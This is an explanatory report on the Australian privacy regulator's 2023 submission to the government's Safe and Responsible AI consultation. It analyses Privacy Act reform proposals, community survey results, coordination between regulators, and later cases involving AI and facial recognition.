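# The Australian privacy regulator's submission to the 2023 Safe and Responsible AI consultation

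## The 2023 consultation, the OAIC and the Privacy Act

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is Australia's independent federal regulator for privacy and freedom of information. In August 2023 it made a submission to "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", a public consultation run by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR). DISR asked whether Australia needed new rules for artificial intelligence. The OAIC (2023) answered that the government should first strengthen existing laws, above all the Privacy Act 1988, and that regulators should coordinate their work.

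### What the department asked

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, opened the consultation by releasing a scientific briefing on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council and a discussion paper from DISR. The discussion paper surveyed the rules in Australia and overseas and explored ways to add to them. In his launch statement, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic said that Australia already had some safeguards and that the government should consider whether they were fit for purpose. The previous government had also consulted on AI and automated decisions, in March 2022, but never published its planned discussion paper, according to HSF Kramer's *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023).

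Australia had no AI-specific statute, but many general laws applied to AI. Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions) Outlined in the Government’s* (2023) lists ten areas, including privacy, consumer, copyright, discrimination and online safety law, plus sector rules for products such as medicines and motor vehicles. DISR's privacy example was Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had scraped Australians' biometric data from the internet. The OAIC had found in 2021 that this broke the Privacy Act. Privacy law could therefore already reach an AI company, and the open question for the consultation was how much it missed.

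DISR put twenty questions to the public, which Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023) reproduces in full. They cover a lot of ground, from definitions to whether the government should ban some uses of AI outright. Three of them matter most for the OAIC's submission:

- Question 2: which risks from AI do existing regulatory approaches fail to cover, and what regulatory action might reduce them?
- Question 4: how should government coordinate its governance of AI?
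- Question 18: how could a risk-based approach to AI fit into existing assessments, "like privacy", without duplicating them?

The OAIC did not work through the twenty in order. It arranged its submission by theme, and took up question 18 most directly.

DISR also set a broad scope. It used "governance" to mean voluntary measures as well as binding ones, and it included automated decision-making, meaning decisions made wholly or partly by software, even where the software uses no AI. The OAIC's submission also distinguished automated decision-making from AI. The distinction matters when reading the later law, because a rule about automated decisions covers a simple scoring formula as well as a neural network, but does not cover uses of AI that make no decisions about people.

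The consultation opened on 1 June 2023. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) extended the closing date from 26 July to 4 August, according to its *Responsible AI Australia have your say* (2023). The OAIC's submission is dated 18 August 2023, two weeks after the close, and the OAIC published it on 21 September. HSF Kramer (2023) reported over 500 submissions in total, of which DISR had published 448.

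### The risk-based approach

Seven of the twenty questions concerned a risk-based approach, in which an organisation's duties grow with the harm its AI system could do. A spam filter would carry almost no duties and a surgical robot many. DISR attached a draft scheme to the discussion paper that drew heavily on the European Union's proposed AI Act and a Canadian directive on automated decisions in government.

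The draft had three risk levels, which *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023) sets out with DISR's examples. Low-risk systems, such as spam filters and general chatbots, have minor effects that are limited, reversible or brief. Medium-risk systems, such as software that assesses loan applicants or evaluates employees, have high impacts that are ongoing and difficult to reverse. High-risk systems, such as robots in surgery or AI making real-time decisions in self-driving cars, have very high impacts that are "systemic, irreversible or perpetual".

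An organisation would determine its risk level and then apply six elements, with the strictness depending on that level. In *Calculated risk*, North (2023) explains what each element might involve.

| Element | What it might involve |
|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Anything from a basic self-assessment to a review by independent experts |
| Notices | Telling people when an organisation uses AI in ways that may materially affect them |
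| Human oversight | A person signs off certain high-risk decisions ("human in the loop") |
| Explanations | Accounts of AI decisions for users, experts and regulators |
| Training | Staff training, possibly with a named employee responsible for overseeing the AI |
| Monitoring and documentation | Anything from internal monitoring to external audits |

The scheme was a draft for comment. DISR asked whether it should be voluntary or mandatory, whether it should bind AI developers, deployers or both, and how it could apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. North also noted that the draft, unlike the European model, had no top tier of forbidden uses, and that DISR only asked whether to have one.

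DISR's scale placed loan and hiring software at medium risk, whereas the EU's draft law classed recruitment systems as high-risk. Australian privacy reformers also proposed treating automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects" on a person as a high privacy risk, and a refused loan could well meet that description. DISR's scale therefore measured something different from the privacy regulator's, and an organisation could find that the same system was medium risk on the first and high risk on the second.

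### The OAIC and the two portfolios

The OAIC protects individuals' privacy under the Privacy Act and other laws, oversees public access to documents the federal government holds, and has functions in government information management. Angelene Falk led it in 2023 as both Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner.

Australia's federal government groups its departments and agencies into portfolios, each under a senior minister. The OAIC and the Privacy Act both belonged to the Attorney-General's portfolio. The Attorney-General's Department advised on changes to the Act, and the Attorney-General, then Mark Dreyfus, would take any amending bill to Parliament. Husic and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) were responsible for AI policy. In a June 2024 submission to a different inquiry, *Online Safety Act Review* (2024), DISR described its role as leading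 coordination across government on safe and responsible AI, while "individual portfolios are responsible for their own legislation".

The OAIC addressed its submission to DISR, but most of the reforms it praised were outside DISR's power to make. DISR could support them or design its own AI rules to fit around them, but it could not amend the Privacy Act. Whether a privacy reform later passed or stalled is therefore not a reliable sign of how DISR responded to the submission.

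### How the Privacy Act works

The Act applies to personal information, which means information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable person. The information does not have to be secret or true. A name and address count, and so does a guess about a named customer's income.

The core of the Act is thirteen Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), which govern the collection, use, disclosure, storage and destruction of information. They bind "APP entities", which are federal government agencies and, with some exceptions, private organisations with an annual turnover of more than $3 million. The exceptions exempt some organisations above that threshold and bring in some below it. Most businesses below the threshold do not have to comply, but a small private clinic does because it provides a health service and holds health information.

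The principles are broad standards, and many of them require "reasonable steps" rather than a set procedure. They also don't mention any particular technology. The Act allows for binding APP codes, which set out in more detail how the principles apply to a certain group or activity. A 2017 code requires federal agencies to carry out a privacy impact assessment (PIA) for every project with a high privacy risk. A PIA is a systematic study of how a project may affect people's privacy, with recommendations for reducing the harm. Private companies had no equivalent general duty in 2023.

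To see where the duties arise, suppose a home insurer with a turnover of $50 million holds records of its customers' names, addresses, possessions and claims.

The insurer may collect only the personal information it reasonably needs for its functions or activities, and only by lawful and fair means (APP 3). It must take reasonable steps to tell customers who is collecting the information, why, and with whom it usually shares such information (APP 5). It also needs a clear and current privacy policy (APP 1).

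Some years later, the insurer decides to train a model on past claims to spot suspicious new ones. The OAIC said explicitly that privacy obligations apply when an organisation uses personal information to train, test or deploy an AI system. Under APP 6, the insurer may use the records to provide insurance, because it collected them for that purpose. For a different, "secondary" purpose, it generally needs the customer's consent, unless the new purpose is related to the old one and the customer would reasonably expect it. Detecting false claims is at least arguably close to running an insurance business. Selling the trained model's predictions to employers would be much harder to defend. People could reasonably disagree about uses between these two, and the insurer makes the first judgement itself.

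The insurer must also take reasonable steps to keep the information accurate (APP 10) and secure, and to destroy or de-identify it once there is no further lawful need for it (APP 11). APP 8 adds conditions if the insurer sends the records to an overseas contractor. If the insurer removes enough detail that nobody is reasonably identifiable, the data stops being personal information and the principles no longer apply, though this may be difficult with detailed claims histories.

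**Decision.** A customer then claims for a stolen bicycle. The model scores the claim as suspicious, and the software refuses it. That score is information about an identifiable person, so the duties on accuracy and security cover it too. The customer can generally ask the insurer to give her access to the information it holds about her (APP 12) and to correct errors in it (APP 13).

In 2023, the customer could not rely on any principle that specifically required the insurer to disclose that software had made the decision, or to explain how. Parliament has since dealt with part of this. From 10 December 2026, according to the OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025), privacy policies must include extra information about certain automated decisions. The OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* describes this information as the kinds of personal information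 that the programs use and the types of decision they make, where a decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The customer would learn from the policy that the insurer uses software to decide some claims, but not why hers failed.

Two changes to the example show the limits of the 2023 law. A federal agency building the same model to decide on payments would very likely have had to do a PIA first. A florist with a turnover of $2 million running a similar model over its customers' orders would probably have had none of these duties.

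### The Privacy Act Review

By the time DISR began asking about AI, the government had been reviewing the Privacy Act for more than two and a half years. The review grew out of an inquiry into digital platforms, rather than AI, by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the competition regulator. In its response to that inquiry, the government promised to examine the Act. Under the terms of reference, reprinted in the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Act Review Discussion Paper* (2021), the review was to consider whether the Act's scope and enforcement mechanisms "remain fit for purpose".

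The Attorney-General's Department issued one paper for comment in October 2020 and a second in October 2021. Large data breaches in 2022 exposed the details of millions of Australians, and Parliament raised the penalties for serious or repeated privacy breaches that November. When the government released the review's report on 16 February 2023, Dreyfus (2023) said in *Landmark Privacy Act Review report released* that the Act had "not kept pace with the changes in the digital world".

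The report's 116 proposals went well beyond AI. *What to Expect from the Review of Australia's Privacy Act* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2023) lists among them a right to have information erased and a new right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. Falk welcomed the report the same day. In the OAIC (2023) statement, she singled out a proposed duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, calling it "a new keystone" of the privacy framework. The OAIC used the same image in its submission to DISR six months later.

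DISR had read the report too. Its discussion paper picked out four of the 116 proposals as bearing directly on transparency in the use of AI:

- **19.1:** privacy policies should set out the types of personal information that organisations use in substantially automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person.
- **19.3:** people should have a right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made.
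- **20.3:** people should have an unqualified right to opt out of targeted advertising.
- **20.9:** organisations should give people clear information about targeting, including their use of algorithms and profiling to recommend content.

The OAIC's submission acknowledged these four but devoted most of its space to others. DISR had made the four public before the OAIC wrote its submission, so any later progress on them is weak evidence that the submission changed anyone's mind.

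The Attorney-General's Department took comments on the report until 31 March 2023 and received about 500 written submissions. The department's *Government response to the Privacy Act Review Report* (2023) confirms that the government replied on 28 September. By the count in IDM's *Government Pledge to Demystify Automated Decision-Making*, the government agreed to 38 of the 116 proposals, agreed "in principle" to 68 and noted the other 10. Agreement in principle meant more consultation before any decision to legislate. The OAIC had signed off its submission on AI almost six weeks before the government replied.

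## The case for existing privacy law and for coordinated regulators

The OAIC mainly asked the government to act on existing laws before creating a separate regime for AI. It did not oppose an AI statute outright or claim that privacy law could handle every risk from AI.

### The argument from existing law

The OAIC reasoned in four steps:

1. The Privacy Act already applies whenever an organisation bound by it uses personal information to train, test or run an AI system.
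2. The Act's principles name no technology, so they keep applying as technology changes. The OAIC called this "future-proofing".
3. Where the principles are too general, binding codes and regulations can add detail.
4. The government should therefore strengthen the Act before it considers a separate AI regime, and should close any gap in privacy protection inside the Act.

The OAIC supported its claim about future-proofing with the example of its own guide to data analytics, published in 2018. In 2023 it was still using the guide to apply principles nearly ten years old to modern analytics. This shows that a regulator can apply old wording to new practices, but not that the wording protects people as well as it once did.

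The consultancy Salinger Privacy's *Submission in response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) traces many privacy laws back to OECD guidelines from 1980, when slow computers and limited memory restricted what anyone could do with a set of records. Those limits protected people without being written into law, and they have since gone. Privacy principles can therefore still apply to every new system but protect people less than they once did.

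The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), made up of the OAIC and three other regulators, argued against detailed rules for a single technology, saying they are rigid and may not cover every organisation they should. But the Privacy Act also has gaps in coverage. Because of its small business exemption, a start-up with revenue of $1 million could in many cases build a tool for ranking job applicants without owing them any duty under the Act. The OAIC replied in a footnote that the Privacy Act Review had proposed removing the exemption's $3 million threshold, but this answers the objection only if Parliament acts on the proposal.

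Another objection is that privacy law does not cover AI that uses no personal information. This is partly a dispute over how the Act defines personal information. A retailer's software might single out one phone and show its owner higher prices without anyone knowing who the owner is. Salinger Privacy argued that the Act's test, whether a person is "reasonably identifiable", no longer covers harms like this, and that the Attorney-General's Department's proposed rewording would not fix the problem. The OAIC could fairly answer that a faulty definition is a reason to amend the Act, and Salinger Privacy would agree, since it thought the Act "well placed" to regulate these risks once amended.

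Other harms do not involve information about people, such as when a badly trained controller causes a factory robot to injure someone. The OAIC's best reply is that it asked DISR to use the Privacy Act only for gaps in *privacy* regulation, and that other laws deal with other harms. This reply succeeds, but it limits the OAIC's argument to privacy. Whether existing law should come first for AI in general then depends on how good those other laws are, which the OAIC's submission did not assess.

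Other submissions agreed with the OAIC about privacy reform but differed over whether it would be enough. UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission to Industry re safe and responsible AI* (2023), a joint university submission, came closest to the OAIC in wanting technology-specific guidance to supplement "generic laws". Digital Rights Watch, an advocacy group, went much further in *Submission* (Floreani, 2023). It considered reform of the Privacy Act essential, but said Australia also needed a federal human rights charter and outright bans on some uses of AI. It distrusted voluntary codes because it did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Salinger Privacy likewise wanted legislation to make the risk-based approach mandatory, and supported the creation of an AI Safety Commissioner.

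### The survey evidence

The OAIC also argued that complying with privacy law was a way to earn public trust in AI, citing its *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2023* (2023) as evidence. DISR had named low trust as one reason for Australia's low adoption of AI.

| Answer | Share | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| AI using my personal information is one of the biggest privacy risks I face | 43% | 1,626 |
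| I am uncomfortable with government agencies using AI and my information to make decisions about me | 54% | 1,642 |
| I am uncomfortable with businesses doing the same | 61% | 1,642 |
| Compliance with strict privacy rules is essential before an organisation uses AI for a decision that might affect me | 69% | 1,642 |

Lonergan Research, a polling company, surveyed 1,916 adults through an online panel between 18 and 28 March 2023 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. It split the questionnaire into modules, so fewer people answered each question about AI.

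The 43% comes from a question that let respondents tick as many risks as they liked. AI came tenth of the sixteen risks listed, far behind data breaches at 74%. When Lonergan asked for the single biggest risk, 4% chose AI. The introduction to the questions about decisions referred to "artificial intelligence or automated decision-making processes" and gave medical diagnosis, credit scores and hiring as examples, so people were reacting to high-stakes decisions by software of any kind.

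The 69% figure is the closest to the OAIC's argument, but it does not show support for the Privacy Act specifically. Only 2% of respondents could name the Act correctly, and the question did not offer a choice between a stronger Privacy Act and a new AI law. Slightly more respondents wanted a right to have a human review the decision (73%) and to know when an organisation was using AI (71%). None of the thirteen privacy principles gives people a right to human review. The answers are good evidence that Australians wanted safeguards on automated decisions, but they reveal little about which statute people thought should contain them.

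The survey is more useful on small business. It found that 77% of respondents thought small businesses should have to protect personal information in the same way as larger ones, and 74% believed they already had to. UNSW Allens Hub wanted DISR to aim for "trustworthiness" rather than trust. No survey can settle whether a system is trustworthy, because people may trust one that doesn't deserve it.

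The OAIC repeated the survey in March 2026, and 69% of 1,504 adults named AI's use of their information among their biggest privacy risks (*Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026*). AI moved from tenth place to fifth, and its 26-percentage-point rise was the largest for any risk whose wording had not changed. The share who called strict privacy rules essential rose from 69% to 76%, though the 2026 wording also covered third-party AI providers.

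Some of the increase may come from a change of method. The OAIC took its 2023 sample from an online research panel and its 2026 sample from a probability-based panel, which recruits people by random selection. Concern about every risk on the list rose between the two surveys, which may be because the new panel was more worried or because concern really increased. The change of panel alone seems unlikely to explain such a large rise in concern about AI.

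The 2026 answers also varied widely by use. Some 64% accepted AI for detecting fraud, but only 25% accepted it for deciding who gets a loan or a benefit. That pattern fits a risk-based approach, which either a privacy law or an AI law could include.

### Avoiding duplication at home and abroad

The OAIC answered DISR's question 18, on avoiding duplication, by matching parts of the draft risk-based scheme to parts of privacy law. An AI impact assessment resembles a privacy impact assessment (PIA) because both require an organisation to identify and reduce a project's risks. The draft scheme's records overlap with the map of information flows in a PIA, and the scheme's notices and explanations overlap with those that the Privacy Act required or that reformers had proposed. The OAIC asked DISR to streamline these duties, and suggested guidance on using the Act's notices and explanations to meet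 the AI requirements too.

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) and an AI assessment overlap only partly. A bank testing a lending model would describe the same data in both. It would also need to check whether the model predicts accurately and treats groups of applicants fairly, which a PIA might cover only lightly. Salinger Privacy therefore put the PIA inside a larger "algorithmic impact assessment", alongside tests for biased data and for attacks that extract training data from a model. This would also avoid duplication, but it makes the AI assessment the main document.

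In 2023 the general duty to carry out PIAs applied only to federal agencies, so most of the duplication had not yet arisen. A company would face two compulsory assessments only if the government adopted DISR's scheme and extended the PIA duty to companies, a change the OAIC also wanted.

The OAIC asked for a privacy framework that is "interoperable" with those of other countries. Personal information crosses borders, and when national rules resemble each other, multinational companies can comply more easily and regulators can more easily run joint investigations. The OAIC wanted consistently high standards, with Australia choosing the elements that suited its economy rather than copying foreign laws whole. It was already discussing AI with its counterparts through a working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of privacy regulators.

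Digital Rights Watch also wanted international alignment, but alignment does not clearly favour the OAIC's preferred order of reform. The European Union was writing an AI Act to apply alongside its data protection law, so a company that wanted the same rules in Sydney and Berlin could reasonably have asked Australia for both kinds of law. Alignment is a reason to raise Australia's privacy standards, but it does not settle whether an AI statute should follow soon after.

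### Coordination between regulators

Privacy, consumer, competition and online safety law increasingly apply to the same companies. The OAIC thought regulators should avoid unnecessary overlap, but it did not object to overlap that was well managed. It was more worried about gaps that leave people exposed to harm, because two regulators with an interest in the same chatbot can agree on who investigates, but no regulator can act on a harm that no law covers.

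The OAIC already had memoranda of understanding with the competition regulator (ACCC), the communications regulator (ACMA), the Australian Digital Health Agency and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. It had also formed DP-REG in March 2022 with the ACCC, ACMA and the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety. DP-REG is an arrangement for sharing information and working together, and has no enforcement powers of its own. In 2023 it had three standing working groups, one of which was preparing a paper on large language models.

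DP-REG made a joint submission to DISR on 26 July 2023, signed by the heads of its four member regulators. In paragraph 3.3, they took the same position on existing law that the OAIC took three weeks later, in nearly the same words. DP-REG (2023) repeated the position in a public statement that September. Agreement among four regulators carries more weight than the view of one, though all four administer existing laws and might be expected to prefer them.

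The joint submission discussed the gaps in those laws more openly than the OAIC's did. Pricing algorithms at competing firms can each learn that higher prices increase profits, and so raise prices together without any agreement between the firms. DP-REG thought some forms of this were probably legal. It also reported that no specific law required digital platforms to identify and block scams. Coordination cannot fix either problem, because regulators cannot enforce laws that do not exist. DP-REG proposed reforming the existing laws and listed several changes that the ACCC had already recommended.

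Paragraph 4.64 is harder to reconcile with putting existing law first. The eSafety Commissioner's powers generally apply only once a product is available to Australians, after its developers have made many of the important safety decisions. DP-REG said the government should consider "ex ante regulatory oversight", or oversight before release. Parliament could add such powers to the Online Safety Act, which the government had already promised to review, so the suggestion is consistent with paragraph 3.3. But a regulator that checks AI products before release, for several kinds of harm at once, looks much like the separate regime that both submissions proposed leaving until later.

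Privacy law has a similar problem with timing, because enforcement often comes after the harm. The OAIC's best reply was that a privacy impact assessment happens at the design stage, when an organisation can still change or drop a project. Salinger Privacy went further and proposed that the Privacy Commissioner or an AI Safety Commissioner should be able to veto projects with a high privacy impact if nobody could reduce the risks satisfactorily. It also proposed "algorithmic disgorgement", an order to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data.

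### How the Act has applied to AI since 2023

In October 2024 the OAIC published two guides that apply its argument to actual systems. One of them, *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models*, interprets the Act broadly. Personal information includes material that a developer scrapes from public websites, as well as a model's inferences and false statements if they are about an identifiable person. A company that wants to train a model on existing customer records will often struggle to show that its customers would have expected this, and the OAIC advised companies in doubt to seek consent. The home insurer in the earlier example would probably find its plan harder to defend than the wording of the principle suggests.

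The Future of Privacy Forum's *OAIC’s Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia* describes the guides as a shift from enforcement to proactive guidance, which partly answers the complaint about timing. The OAIC conceded, though, that a developer may be unable to assess the privacy effects of a general-purpose model before building it, because the model's purposes are so broad. The OAIC recommended that developers start a privacy impact assessment early and update it as they learn more.

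Guidance is only the regulator's reading of the law, so cases are a better test. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED, Australia's largest medical imaging network, gave the company Annalise.ai just under 30 million patient studies, each a complete imaging session, to train diagnostic AI. I-MED neither told the patients nor asked for their consent. According to the OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, the regulator began asking questions in September 2024, after media reports.

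The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, closed the inquiries without further action in 2025. I-MED had scrambled names and patient numbers, shifted dates at random and blacked out text on and near the edges of the scans. Its contract also barred Annalise.ai from making the data identifiable again. Kind accepted that the data was no longer personal information, apart from a very small number of errors that the companies had corrected.

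I-MED's case supports both sides. The Privacy Act gave the company a strong reason to remove identifying details, which made patients' privacy safer. But because the Act does not cover de-identified data, a company could train a commercial AI system on millions of people's scans without giving them notice or a choice. Giving patients a say in such projects would require a rule that the Act does not contain. The case also supports the complaint about enforcement, since the inquiries began more than two and a half years after the last transfer.

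Bunnings, a hardware chain, used facial recognition in 62 stores at times between 2018 and 2021 to spot repeat offenders. Kind ruled in 2024 that this broke the Act. Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which decided the case on 4 February 2026 (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*).

The OAIC won on the Act's reach. As it noted on the day of the ruling, the tribunal agreed that even a momentary capture of someone's face counts as collecting personal information. The tribunal also upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly notified customers and had lacked proper governance, and held that the company should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment that considered privacy. This requirement is close to a PIA duty for a private company, and the tribunal based it on general principles that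 mention neither AI nor impact assessments.

Kind lost on the central question of whether Bunnings needed consent. She and the tribunal both asked whether the technology suited the problem, whether less intrusive options existed, and whether its use was proportionate. Kind thought Bunnings had failed this test, but the tribunal thought it had passed for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting people in its stores.

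Two careful decision-makers thus applied the same standard to the same facts and disagreed. A retailer planning a similar system in 2018 could hardly have predicted the result. The OAIC did not mention this drawback of flexible principles in its submission. Digital Rights Watch had asked DISR for a ban on one-to-many facial recognition, which compares each face with a database. A ban would have settled the matter in advance, but it would also have prohibited a use that the tribunal found justified.

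Commentators read the ruling differently. The title of Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* gives the pessimistic view. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* stresses that the outcome depended on Bunnings' specific circumstances and that the bar for lawful use remains high. Kind did not appeal, but in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* she told retailers not to treat the ruling as a "green light". The tribunal will hear a similar case about Kmart in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

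### The requests

The OAIC made the first five of these requests, and the last comes from DP-REG's joint submission:

1. The government should strengthen existing laws, including the Privacy Act, before it considers a separate AI regime.
2. Where AI exposes a gap in privacy protection, the government should look to close it through the Privacy Act.
3. If the government requires AI impact assessments, notices or explanations, it should streamline them with their Privacy Act equivalents, for example through guidance.
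4. Australia's privacy law should be interoperable with overseas regimes at a consistently high standard, without copying any of them whole.
5. The government's approach to AI should provide for coordination between regulators.
6. The government should consider regulatory oversight that begins before companies release AI products to the public.

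## The changes to the Privacy Act that the OAIC wanted

The four proposals DISR had picked out were mainly about telling people what organisations do with their information and letting them opt out of advertising. The OAIC focused mostly on proposals that would make organisations justify what they do. The Privacy Act Review wrote these proposals for all personal information, and the OAIC argued that they would reduce AI's privacy risks by raising the general standard. The Australian Government's *Government Response* (2023) reprints the text of each one.

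### The fair and reasonable test

Proposal 12.1 would require every collection, use and disclosure of personal information to be "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", judged from the perspective of a reasonable person. The OAIC called this a new "keystone" for the Act and compared it to a safety standard, which protects people even if they don't check anything.

The Act already had a narrower fairness rule in 2023. Collection had to be reasonably necessary and carried out by "lawful and fair means". But APP 6 limited later use mainly by purpose, and no principle expressly required the use itself to be fair.

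The Review listed seven factors that could count in deciding whether a practice is fair and reasonable:

- whether the person would reasonably expect it
- the type of information, its sensitivity and how much of it is involved
- whether the organisation reasonably needs it for its functions
- the risk of unjustified harm
- whether the benefit is large enough to justify the effect on privacy
- the child's best interests, if the information relates to a child
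- the objects of the Act

To weigh benefit against privacy, a decision-maker could consider how far the practice intrudes on someone's affairs, whether a less intrusive method would work as well at a similar cost, and what the organisation has done to limit the harm.

Under proposal 12.3, the test would apply even where the person had consented, but not to uses under the exceptions in APP 6.2, such as those that a law requires. One of those exceptions allows related uses that people would reasonably expect, and organisations that train AI on old customer records often rely on it. Read literally, the proposal would have left many training projects outside the test. The Australian Government gave a narrower list of exempt exceptions that left this one out, so the test would cover those projects.

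### The lender and the retailer

The OAIC gave two examples of AI systems that might fail the test. In one, a financial institution automates its decisions on applications with a model that infers other information about the applicant and uses it in the decision. The OAIC did not specify the inference. Suppose a bank's model processes six months of a woman's transactions, infers from payments to a family lawyer and a removalist that her marriage is ending, and rates her as a risk.

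The bank had notified her that it would use her transactions to assess her application, so it could argue that it had collected them for that purpose. Using them for that purpose needed no further consent. In 2023 the Act generally required consent only for collecting sensitive information, such as health information, and marital status is not in that category. Consent would not have protected her much anyway, because an applicant who needs the loan will agree.

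The fair and reasonable test would apply to the use itself. Most applicants expect a bank to examine their income and debts, but few expect it to draw conclusions about their marriage. The bank could also have asked the applicant directly what income she expected to have. Its use of her information would probably fail the test for these reasons, although the OAIC said only that such a use "may" be unfair, particularly where the applicant did not expect it. An inference would not fail merely because it creates new information. Most applicants would expect a bank to infer a stable income from regular salary payments.

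The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform*, a consultation paper on a draft bill of August 2026, supports this reading. Describing a practice in a notice does not by itself make it reasonably expected, and people have no genuine choice when the terms are "take it or leave it". The draft would also treat AI inferences as collected information. If the model had inferred a pregnancy, the bank would have collected sensitive information and would generally have needed consent.

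The OAIC's other example was an AI system that uses personal information to advertise the same product to different people at different prices. Suppose a retailer offers a fridge to most customers for $1,100, but offers it to one customer for $1,250 because her searches suggest her fridge has just broken. Its privacy policy mentions "personalised offers", and she accepted the terms when she opened her account. Under the law as it stood in 2023, the retailer could argue that it had notified her of this use and obtained her consent.

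Under the proposed test, the retailer would have to defend the price difference. Customers would probably not expect their searches to raise a price, and the retailer gets all the benefit. In its 2026 paper, the department considered a practice unlikely to be proportionate if it puts people at significant risk mainly for the organisation's benefit. People could disagree about whether $150 is significant. The test would not prohibit all personal pricing. A student discount, for example, also uses personal information to set prices, but students know about it and gain from it.

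In the pricing example, the retailer may not know who the shopper is, and could then argue that it holds no personal information about her. The OAIC did not cite Proposal 20.8, which would have closed this gap by applying the same fairness standard to "targeting". The Review defined targeting to include tailoring offers with unidentified data.

### Certainty for businesses

A bank about to spend a year building a lending model needs to know which inferences it may use, and seven factors with no fixed weights do not give it a clear answer. Even ADMA's *Fair and reasonable test explained*, a marketing industry guide, concedes that the test sounds ambiguous and subjective, but says that the standard is objective and that the listed factors and official guidance would help businesses apply it. The Australian Government expected that guidance, the regulator's rulings and court decisions would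 define the test over time.

Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, has argued that the existing law is already close to the proposed test. According to an account by Chong Shao of the privacy consultancy IIS, she said at an event in June 2025 that "reasonably necessary" and "lawful and fair" come close to "fair and reasonable", and that fairness should cover an organisation's purposes as well as its methods. She also welcomed court challenges, since even a loss for the regulator clarifies the law. If she is right, businesses already face a similar standard when they collect information. But court cases take years, and the company in the test case pays to clarify the law for everyone else. In the Bunnings case, the regulator and the tribunal applied a similar balancing exercise and reached opposite results.

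The OAIC had made a better proposal earlier, in the *Executive summary* of its recommendations on privacy reform. It paired the fairness duty with binding instruments for areas that need specific rules, and suggested prohibiting some high-risk activities. For example, a code for lenders could list the inferences they may use, and the general duty would cover practices that nobody had foreseen. The OAIC's submission to DISR mentioned codes as a feature of the Act but did not request one for AI or propose any bans.

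Shao worries that a flexible test could weaken privacy. Shao and a colleague, Malcolm Crompton, have also warned that organisations might learn to game it. The 2026 draft would replace the existing principles on collection, use and disclosure with what Shao calls "a more discretionary balancing test". This criticism applies much less to the Review's proposal, which the OAIC supported in 2023. That proposal would have kept most of the existing rules and added the test, so an organisation would have had to satisfy both.

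### Assessments, records and notices

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) was only recommended practice outside the federal agencies that the 2017 code covered. The OAIC's *Guide to undertaking privacy impact assessments* presents a PIA as a way to identify the procedures an organisation needs in order to comply with the Act.

Proposal 13.1 would require all entities covered by the Australian Privacy Principles to complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before starting any activity "likely to have a significant impact on the privacy of individuals", and to give it to the OAIC on request. The OAIC named personalised advertising and automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects as possible high-risk activities. The bank would almost certainly need a PIA for its lending model, and the retailer would probably need one for its prices.

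A PIA would make the bank examine the marriage inference before launch, while the feature was still easy to remove. But the bank would decide for itself whether the project was high-risk, and would write its own assessment. Nobody would have to approve the project, and the OAIC would see the PIA only if it asked. A PIA would therefore do more good alongside the fairness test, which would give the bank a standard for assessing the inference.

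Proposal 15.1 would make organisations record their purposes for handling personal information by the time they collect it, and record any secondary purpose by the time they act on it. In 2023 they had to tell people why they were collecting information, but the Act contained no express duty to keep such a record. If a bank later decided to train a model on old loan files, it would have to record that purpose. An investigator could then check the bank's explanation against that record. The proposal would not limit which purposes the bank could choose.

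Proposal 15.2 would make a senior employee responsible for privacy, though that person could also have other duties. Chambers' *Privacy Act Review Report key points and what it means for business* describes these accountability proposals as clarifying and building on existing obligations. The OAIC expected the records and the senior officer to "drive behavioural change", but it gave no evidence, and an executive with a full-time job elsewhere in the company might change very little.

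Proposal 10.1 would require the notices that organisations already gave when collecting information to be clear, current, concise and understandable. Proposal 10.2 would require those notices to cover three more topics: any high-risk use of the information, where people can read about their rights, and the types of information that may go overseas. A bank that automated its loan decisions, for example, would have to say so in the notice itself.

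Longer lists of topics tend to produce longer notices. To address this, the Review proposed guidance confirming that organisations need to include only relevant matters. Even a good notice helps only people who read it and have a real alternative, so the OAIC also wanted a duty that did not depend on notices.

### Rights for individuals

The Australian Government acknowledged in its response that people's existing rights to see and correct their personal information did not let them ask how an organisation was using it or ask for it to be deleted.

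Proposal 18.1 would add a right to an explanation. On request, an organisation would have to summarise what it had done with someone's information and name the source of anything it had obtained indirectly. The loan applicant could find out that the bank had inferred a separation. A separate proposal, 19.3, which is one of DISR's four, would cover how the model reached its decision.

The right to object, in proposal 18.2, would require an organisation to answer an objection in writing and give reasons, but not to stop what the person objected to. The OAIC supported this right in the text of its submission, although the footnotes cite only proposals 18.1 and 18.3.

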